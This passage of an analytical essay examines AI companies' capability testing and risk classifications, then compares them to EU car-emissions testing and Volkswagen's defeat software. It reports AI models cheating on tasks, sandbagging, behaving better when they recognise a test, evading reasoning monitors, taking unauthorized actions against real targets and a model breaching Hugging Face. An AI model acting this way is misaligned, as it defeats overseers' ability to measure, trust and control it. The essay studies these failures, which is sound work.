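It is hard to know whether elicitation has worked, because nobody knows what a model can really do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Roger (2024) solved this problem by building models with known abilities. Each model used certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Roger then tested whether fine-tuning could recover the hidden abilities without the password.

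Fine-tuning a model on only a few high-quality demonstrations of a task was often enough to recover an ability that had been locked behind a password. It could also release other hidden abilities, even those locked with a different password. These results suggest that fine-tuning on good examples protects a company fairly well against missing what its model can do.

But Roger warned that the method may fail when there are no good demonstrations, for instance because the model is better at the task than any human demonstrator. In 2024 that was mostly a concern about future models. Companies now have thresholds for models that could replace leading scientists, and good demonstrations of work at that level are scarce. A model that hid its abilities strategically might also be harder to unlock than one that researchers had trained to hide them unless given a password.

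OpenAI used fine-tuning in this way before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version was below High. Anyone could try the same thing once the weights were public. A below-High rating is much stronger when it is based on this kind of test than when it is based only on questioning the finished product.

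Anthropic put less effort into some of its tests of Opus 4.6. According to METR, Anthropic's evidence on whether the model could disguise its reasoning did not involve strong methods such as fine-tuning. Another test measured whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was "clearly under-elicited" and that it had no confidence in the result, so the test couldn't rule out that ability.

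Testing flaws can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, Anthropic treated the model's score as roughly the most it could achieve. METR expected more training to raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiment had faults and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported.

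### Less time to test

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave people to test its models. GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the new o3 model had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the process and that testing had become less thorough. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

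Of the evidence on testing effort, this points most directly to competition, because the sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. But the sources were anonymous and described two models from one company. Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort. A company with automated tests can do more in a week than it once did in a month, and GPT-4's six months may have included long periods with little testing.

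Automation has limits, however. METR says the 1,000 or so runs in its standard evaluation should take about a day in theory. The whole process actually takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails and people have to check suspicious results. Some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had less than a week, which would not have been enough for this one evaluation.

Outside testers often face similar limits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often give these testers little time, information and access to the model, which can make their tests less rigorous. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) examined an early snapshot and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before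 Anthropic published the system card. If Anthropic kept training the model after that snapshot, the released version may have been more capable than the one METR tested.

In other ways, outsiders now see more than they did. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and arranged an interview with an employee who studies how AI affects the company's research. METR relied mainly on this information and used its own tests as a supplement. This gave METR a broader view of the model but made its judgment more dependent on Anthropic.

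### Tests that models have outgrown

To rule out a dangerous ability, a company needs tasks that a dangerous model could do but its own model can't. A test is saturated when the model can do nearly everything in it. The score then sets a lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit.

Within about a year, METR's tests became much less able to set such a limit. In November 2025, METR could still place the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes. By May 2026, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to make, partly because someone has to measure how long people take to do them. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

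In June, METR (2026) tried to quickly find the limits of Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not establish an upper limit. Mythos 5 sometimes misread complicated instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but said greater confidence would require more time, tests and information.

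Later that month, METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
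| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The usual method counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate a model that might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success can overestimate it. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A company with a cut-off of 40 hours could reach opposite conclusions depending on which method it used, even if it reported the result accurately.

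METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgment was sensible given the evidence, but the trend is least reliable when a model's capabilities jump unexpectedly, which is when a correct classification matters most.

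Such jumps do happen. One group of researchers built tests of how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that models could pass a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at around 15 to 40 minutes, and it was already close to saturating the tests.

When a model saturates a company's tests, the company can build harder ones, treat the model as over the threshold, or rely on softer evidence such as staff surveys and general trends. The last option takes the least effort and leaves the most room for the company's own expectations to influence the result. It can still produce the right answer, but it makes a conclusion that the model is below the threshold less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, for example, places the model below the company's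 second chemical and biological threshold with some uncertainty.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured this effect by giving two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without this sentence and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

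The experiment took only a couple of days and tested the sentence in a single artificial environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The findings also concern what the model chose to do, not what it could do. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its conduct looks safer, but its score on a hacking test falls only if it deliberately holds back. The evidence that current models change their conduct when they suspect a test is much stronger than the evidence that they hide dangerous skills.

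Recognizing a test can even raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A company that took such a score at face value would overestimate the model's search ability, though the model would have shown a different and perhaps more worrying skill.

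Anthropic's measurements suggest that models increasingly act on suspicions that they are being tested. In an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. Those signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell whether the suspicion made the model behave only slightly better, which would leave the audit useful, or kept it from sabotaging its users' work, which would make the audit close to worthless.

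Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by reading a model's reasoning. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be holding back (*Progress Report*, 2025). METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Reading the reasoning works only if a model has to write down its plans. In its March 2026 review, METR mentioned preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 and other recent models, with their written reasoning turned off, could sometimes evade monitoring.

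### Less effort, or older tests?

The main evidence that companies put less effort into testing over time is that OpenAI shortened its testing periods between 2023 and 2025. There is more evidence that the tests have become outdated, since METR reached the limits of what its own tasks could measure with models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A weak test in 2026 doesn't prove that standards have fallen, because early testing wasn't always thorough either. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests.

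The two explanations overlap, since tests become outdated only if nobody replaces them. If a company spends the same amount on testing each year while its models become much more capable, it will have weaker evidence that they lack dangerous capabilities. If its income and research budget are growing quickly, not spending more on tests is also a choice about how much effort to put into testing.

Retesting old models could help show whether companies are testing less thoroughly or their tests are outdated. The retesters would have to use only techniques available at each model's launch, or they would blame the original testers for not using methods that didn't yet exist. Suppose a company's 2024 model scored 40% at launch, and a patient team now gets 45% from it. If the 2026 model also scored 40% at launch but a retest gives 60%, the company has missed more of what its newer model could do,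 which suggests that its testers had too little time or didn't try hard enough. If the gap stays at five points while each new model solves more of the tasks, the tests are outdated.

Companies would need to keep their old models and record the version, number of attempts, limits on time and text, staff hours and computing power used in each test. Anthropic's old 1% rule for elicitation would have produced part of this record.

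## When have companies classified their models upward?

The best evidence against a simple trend toward leniency is that companies have several times assigned a model a higher danger level without proof that it belonged there. The number of these decisions shows little, because models keep improving. It is more informative to ask how strong the evidence was when a company acted, what the company gave up by doing so, and whether the safeguards matched what it had earlier promised for that level.

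### Two precautionary calls in biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 without establishing that the model was over the biological threshold. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but said it could no longer do so. In one of its trials, participants who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

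Anthropic's policy at the time required it to apply ASL-3 once it could no longer show that a model was far enough from the threshold, so the decision was no stricter than the policy required. But the evidence was ambiguous, and a company looking for a lenient answer could have argued that a factor of two and a half was still safe.

Anthropic added classifiers, automatic filters that block conversations about biological weapons, and tightened its security. Its controls now include limits on how much data can leave its systems and a requirement that two people approve any access to the model's weights, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, but Anthropic had been developing the classifiers for months and announced no delay.

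OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations about biology and banned accounts that broke the rules. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had set out its plans for stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold.

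OpenAI's framework requires it to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but not to treat every doubtful model as having crossed it. OpenAI therefore went further than the framework required in this decision. But in both cases the safeguards were ready and the product went on sale on the day of the announcement, so these decisions don't show what a company does when declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would delay its release.

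### OpenAI and Astra

Astra is a harder test, because declaring it dangerous interrupted OpenAI's research. OpenAI made that decision after seriously underestimating another model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do.

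OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was its staff's use of models and its most advanced training runs. It concluded from later tests that the safeguards it already used in its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had adequate protections but had not applied them where it thought the danger was low.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. On 6 August, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and announced this the next day. It then paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its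 hacking ability.

OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, almost four weeks after the first announcement. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model, so four weeks is only a rough estimate of the delay.

#### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was too high because Astra's training data included information about some of the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found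 two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections, and in a separate test it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

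OpenAI gave the model a Critical rating, although the rating was burdensome. It did not cite the unsolved challenges or argue that one browser and one operating system fall short of the "many" critical systems the threshold requires, as a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have done.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, later provided independent support for the Critical rating. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both versions of Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while Sol never succeeded. The institute considers the result consistent with the rating. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power, according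 to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because no security team was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Even so, an outside assessor with no product to sell agreed with OpenAI's classification. The gap between Astra and Sol also partly supports OpenAI's decision to leave Sol at High, though Sol had taken part in an attack on a real company.

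OpenAI was less sure where to set the cut-offs in biology. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four tests for Critical biological ability, and Astra scored below the cut-off on each. On one, which asked models to predict how mutations affect a protein, it scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60. OpenAI called most of these cut-offs difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's scores were mostly close to Sol's, so the finding that Astra is below Critical is plausible, but it depends on cut-offs that OpenAI expects to change.

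#### Safeguards and costs

OpenAI extended its monitoring to every customer's use of Astra with tools, at what it called "significant compute cost", on top of the roughly 20% overhead for its own training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the monitoring system might mistakenly stop customers' legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

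The ordinary version of Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks, including requests for a working demonstration of an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving an assigned hacking task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

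Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI therefore relied more heavily on monitoring just as it became less reliable. OpenAI classified Astra strictly, but that doesn't establish whether the safeguards were sufficient, and neither does the British test, which was run with safeguards off.

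### Anthropic's rising risk ratings

Anthropic has gradually raised its estimate of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting on aims of their own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for previous models. In August 2026, it raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

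The main reason was a test by the AI Security Institute in late July, in which models had their safeguards removed and were deliberately given internet access. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real targets, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

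According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised the rating even though it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". It gave weight to a warning its formal reasoning didn't fully capture, whereas a company looking for a lenient answer would be expected to do the opposite. But a higher rating in a risk report doesn't trigger a fixed set of safeguards, so this decision was much less burdensome than OpenAI's.

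Anthropic had found another way to limit the influence of doubtful classifications. In its February sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it would write such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Each report would meet the standard required above the company's lower AI research threshold, whether or not the model had crossed it. Anthropic could therefore no longer avoid this duty by finding that a model was below the threshold.

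#### Eleven months without filters

The August report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters on contractors' platforms. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first applied ASL-3, until April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the contracting firms, had about 133 million exchanges with the models on these platforms.

The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later used a newer model to search the transcripts it had kept. Apart from authorised attempts to test the safeguards, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. The company argued that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. That makes a disaster less likely, but it doesn't excuse the failure to notice the gap for eleven months.

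The Next Web considered this more serious than the higher misalignment rating, which got most of the press coverage. Mowshowitz thought moderately better of Anthropic afterwards, provided that it had not left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. The disclosure is evidence of candour, but the gap shows that outsiders can't assume safeguards are working everywhere just because a model has a strict label.

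### Delays that no threshold required

Anthropic has also held models back because of their hacking ability, although its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. It restricted its Mythos models to selected organisations and waited to offer a general version until it had built stronger filters. Claude Fable 5, the public model, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader filters.

The delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced in November 2026 was also voluntary. It applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and is meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues, so much of the work on better models can go on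 during the delay.

The six-week delay may weaken Anthropic's market position even if it hardly affects when dangerous models arrive. It is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial disadvantage than that its caution makes the world much safer. The delay is also not a classification, because Anthropic could have announced it without deciding that any model was over a threshold.

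### Did the labels keep their consequences?

Companies are probably more willing to assign a model a higher danger level when that level requires less of them, so classifications could rise while the duties attached to them shrink. The table compares what the companies had promised to do at each level with what they did when their models reached it.

| Upward call | Earlier promise | What the company did | Change |
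|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Filters, and security against all but the most sophisticated state-backed insiders | Added filters and security, but excluded more insiders and left contractors' platforms unfiltered | Somewhat weaker |
| High in biology for ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Repeat the tests with safeguards on and show medium risk or lower | Added refusals, monitoring and bans, and judged them sufficient | Looser check, but safeguards not clearly weaker |
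| Critical in cybersecurity for Astra (September 2026) | Halt development until the company has specified Critical safeguards | Paused some work, continued the rest under stricter controls, then released the model | Weaker than a full halt |
| "Low" misalignment risk at Anthropic (August 2026) | No safeguards tied to the rating | Raised the rating | No change |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold (November 2026) | Security against hostile states, or a pause | Committed to monitoring, security research and more systematic tests | Much weaker |

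Anthropic kept most of its promises for Opus 4, although it narrowed the security standard eight days before the release. The gap in the filters appears to have been an oversight rather than a policy. The ChatGPT agent case is harder to judge. By July 2025, OpenAI no longer had to pass its original check, but it might have passed anyway, since good safeguards could have reduced the measured risk to medium.

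Astra is the most disputable case. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's August plan to "slow down development" until the right safeguards were in place, which is milder than the halt in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the rating, or that the controls it listed on 7 August were the specification the framework called for. Outsiders had no published standard to check those controls against, because the framework describes safeguards for High models but leaves those for Critical models to be specified later.

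The order of events also helped OpenAI. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and confirmed the rating four days later, so Astra was never fully halted while formally rated Critical. But if OpenAI had been trying to avoid disruption, it could have said nothing until the safeguards were ready. Instead, it announced its doubts on 7 August and accepted the disruption immediately.

The 2023 beta of OpenAI's framework allowed a release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. That rule might have prevented part of the Astra release. The public version, which refuses advanced hacking requests, might have met the condition. The version for approved testers, who can use those abilities, would have had more difficulty unless careful selection of the testers counted as a safeguard.

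The claim that companies raise their models' risk labels while weakening the consequences is right about Anthropic's AI research threshold and partly right about Astra, but it fits the two biological risk classifications poorly. The promises companies weakened most were those that could have stopped their work. Still, OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to Astra than to any of its earlier models, so the rating had real consequences even though it did not stop the company's work.

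### Publicity and restricted sales

A Critical rating can also advertise a model. OpenAI gave news of the August slowdown to Axios first. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) points out that OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, within hours of Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. When OpenAI released Astra two days later, it welcomed customers to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

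Publicity may explain how OpenAI announced the rating, but it explains the pause less well. Holding back a large training run for weeks is expensive, and the company could have promoted Astra's hacking skills without doing so. Publicity doesn't explain Anthropic's August disclosures either. A model's skill at finding software flaws may impress customers, but learning that it attacked strangers or that its maker left the bioweapon filters off probably won't.

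Reputation can also affect safety standards more slowly, through hiring. Amodei asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff raises standards, against the pressure from competition for customers to lower them. He bases this on his own experience, and it reflects well on his company.

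Restricted sales probably matter more than publicity, because they let a company declare a model dangerous and still earn money from it. OpenAI was already selling restricted access before it rated any model Critical. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that customers could apply for different tiers of access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, including a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests. With Astra, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. It planned to release the rest of the model to ordinary subscribers within days.

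This reduces what a company loses by classifying a model strictly, without necessarily making the public less safe. It works for hacking because a company can sell the dangerous skills only to defenders, who will pay for them, and still sell the model's other skills widely. But when a model speeds up AI research, the company itself is the main user of the dangerous ability, so restricting outside customers would leave most of the risk in place.

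## What happened when carmakers and factories had their emissions checked by people they paid?

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, a national authority has to certify that the model meets the rules, a step called type approval. In the 2000s and 2010s, the authority rarely ran the tests itself. It relied on a testing company, known as a technical service, which either tested the car or watched the carmaker test it in the carmaker's own laboratory. The carmaker chose and paid this company. Carmakers could also apply in any member country, because an approval from one was valid in all of them. A strict testing company therefore risked losing customers to a more lenient one abroad.

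The carmaker also prepared the test car. The test measured, among other things, the carbon dioxide the car emitted per kilometre, and in 2009 the EU adopted limits on the average for each maker's new cars. The test lasted about 20 minutes and took place on rollers set to reproduce the resistance of the air and the road. To find that resistance, the carmaker let the car coast on a track and measured how quickly it slowed. It could use a very smooth track and tyres that rolled easily. In the laboratory, it could choose the warm end of the permitted temperature range and start with a fully charged battery, so that the engine didn't have to recharge it. It could then declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the one it had measured.

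The rules allowed these choices or failed to forbid them, and each had little effect alone. But if a carmaker uses six such choices and each lowers the result by 4%, the official figure falls to 78% of what it would have been (0.96⁶ ≈ 0.78). The car then emits 28% more than its official figure, even if its owner drives it exactly as the test prescribes.

### Official figures and real fuel use

Carbon dioxide is easy to check afterwards, because a litre of petrol releases about the same amount wherever a car burns it. Anyone who knows how far a car has gone and how much fuel it used can calculate its emissions. A petrol car that uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres emits about 159 grams per kilometre. If its official figure is 114 grams, the gap is

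(159 − 114) / 114 ≈ 39%

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, made this comparison for about 1.3 million cars, using 15 sources in eight countries, including fuel-card records and Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log the fuel they put in their cars. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) found that the average gap grew from about 8% for cars new in 2001 to 39% for those new in 2017. The 2016 edition had put the gap at 42% for 2015. The exact figures depend on the sample. Using Spritmonitor.de alone, ICCT now estimates that the gap rose from 4% in 2001 to about 37% in 2016.

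The growth of the gap between official and real-world emissions is more suspicious than its size. Hills, traffic and cold mornings would create some gap even if every carmaker tested scrupulously, but drivers are unlikely to have become so much more wasteful in 16 years. According to ICCT (2016), the gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015. Carmakers had more to gain from a low official figure in those years than before, because the EU had just adopted its limits and many countries were taxing cars by their official emissions.

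Some of the growth has innocent causes. If heating and air conditioning always add 14 grams per kilometre, they add 8% to a car with an official figure of 170 grams and 12% to one with a figure of 120. The percentage gap would therefore grow as cars got cleaner, even if testing stayed the same, but this accounts for only a few percentage points. Some fuel-saving technology may also work better in the laboratory than on the road.

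In the ICCT's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, Uwe Tietge said it was "no surprise" that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption had grown much less in the United States, where independent testers have long re-checked cars already on the road. American carmakers also run most of their own tests, so the comparison suggests that re-checking matters more than who does the first test. But the two markets differ in other ways, including their cars, taxes and test procedures.

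### The gap since the 2017 reform

In September 2017, the EU began replacing the old test with a more realistic one, the WLTP. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compared the two using the German website. For cars new in 2018, the gap was 30% against the old official figures but only about 8% against the new ones. Drivers' habits can't have changed that much within a year, so most of the old gap must have come from the test.

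The carmakers' trade association, ACEA, had objected to the ICCT's data. It told Euractiv in *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* that the sample was "not fully representative" and that the only official source was the fuel meters built into new cars since 2021. Those meters have since shown a larger gap than the drivers' website did. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from 7.8 million cars and found that emissions from petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids, were 18% above the official figures for cars new in 2021 and 19% above for 2023. The meters probably show a larger gap because the website mostly covers private cars, while company cars tend to have larger gaps.

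| Year the cars were new | Official test | Source of road data | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 15 sources, eight countries | 8% |
| 2017 | Old | 15 sources, eight countries | 39% |
| 2018 | Old | German drivers' website | 30% |
| 2018 | New | German drivers' website | 8% |
| 2021 | New | Built-in fuel meters | 18% |
| 2023 | New | German drivers' website | 12% |
| 2023 | New | Built-in fuel meters | 19% |

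The European Commission first calculated the gap from an earlier batch of meter readings. For cars new in 2021, it was 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. On any of these measures, the reform greatly reduced the gap. The gap has since grown slowly, though the website's data suggest that it stopped growing in 2024. It also varies by maker under the same test. Toyota's average gap for 2021–2023 was 9%, while Renault's and Fiat's were 26%.

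Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap, mainly because the rules base the official figure on an assumed share of electric driving. These cars run on a battery that the owner charges from the mains, with an engine for when it runs out. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on electricity. If the assumed electric share is 85%, the official figure is 22.5 grams. If the actual share is only 30%, the car emits 105 grams, almost five times as much.

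In September, the European Environment Agency (2026) published the newest official data, which extend to cars new in 2024. From these data, T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* puts the average plug-in hybrid's emissions at 145 grams on the road and 24 grams in official tests. T&E, which campaigns for cleaner transport, says that ACEA is lobbying against a correction to the formula due in 2027. An earlier correction, in 2025, led carmakers to improve their cars. T&E's *Still smoking* found that, for the models they upgraded, longer electric ranges offset about three quarters of the rise in official emissions.

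A carmaker doesn't always benefit from a low emissions figure. The EU planned to base its 2025 targets on 2020 results from the new test, so a carmaker with a high figure in 2020 would have an easier target later. T&E's *Ending the cheating and collusion* accused the industry of planning to test cars twice, aiming for low results on the old test and high ones on the new. It calculated that an extra 10 grams on the new test would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected from the 2025 rules. This was a campaign group's accusation about future conduct, but it shows why a researcher has to work out whether a company benefits from a high or low figure before looking for bias.

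Authorities now also re-check cars after approval. In April 2026, Sweden's transport authority reported that emissions from one family of cars, all from the same maker, differed from the official values by 6 grams per kilometre. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1907* (2026) applied that difference to every car of the family registered in 2024, which changed the figure used to judge whether the maker had met its target. Under the old system, carmakers had much less reason to worry that a favourable test result would later have consequences for them.

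### Volkswagen's software

Most of the carbon dioxide gap came from choices that the rules permitted. Volkswagen, however, broke the law on a different group of pollutants, nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on, then turned them down during normal driving. Pumping up a car's tyres for a test makes its measured results look better, whereas Volkswagen's software changed how the car itself worked once it left the laboratory.

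The ICCT helped to expose the fraud almost by accident. It wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean, and expected to find proof in models sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter. In 2013, it had engineers at West Virginia University fit portable emissions meters to three diesel cars and drive them on public roads, one of them from Los Angeles to Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

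The two Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests, so regulators in California and Washington asked the company to explain. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars in December 2014, but further road tests still found high emissions. The regulators threatened to withhold approval of the next year's models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software, which was in about 11 million of its cars worldwide. Clean Energy Wire (2024) notes that the old European test had largely failed to catch carmakers that under-reported their emissions.

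American regulators already re-checked cars, as Tietge pointed out, but mostly in laboratories, where the software made a car pass every time. Only a test under different conditions could reveal that the car's emissions were higher elsewhere. AI companies face a related problem when a model detects that it is being tested, although the model may change its behaviour without anyone designing it to.

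### Competing inspection shops in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, looks for the effect of competition among testers, which neither the European gap nor Volkswagen's fraud isolates. It studies the emissions tests that New York State requires for cars already on the road. Private garages carry out these tests, and drivers choose which garage to visit. The state restricts the fee, so a garage can't win customers by charging much less. But it can attract them by passing cars that should fail, since the owner of a failed car has to pay for repairs and a second test.

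The researchers used the records of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which helps to explain their leniency. Newly opened garages were more lenient too, apparently to build a customer base.

Pierce and Snyder write in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* that an inspector can pass a dirty car in several ways, such as testing a cleaner car in its place or diverting the exhaust away from the equipment. They found that 27 American states left inspections to competing private firms, so the incentive to pass dirty cars was common.

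One serious weakness of the New York study is that nobody assigned the garages to their locations at random or re-tested the 28 million cars. If garages cluster in places where people maintain their cars well, their pass rates would be higher even if every inspector were honest. But that wouldn't explain why those garages lost more of the customers they failed. The combined evidence makes it likely that competition increased leniency, at least where garages couldn't compete on price.

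The emissions evidence is stronger than the disputed research on credit ratings, but it also concerns assessors paid by the companies they assess. It would apply more directly to AI if AI companies had to hire outside assessors and could choose among them.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

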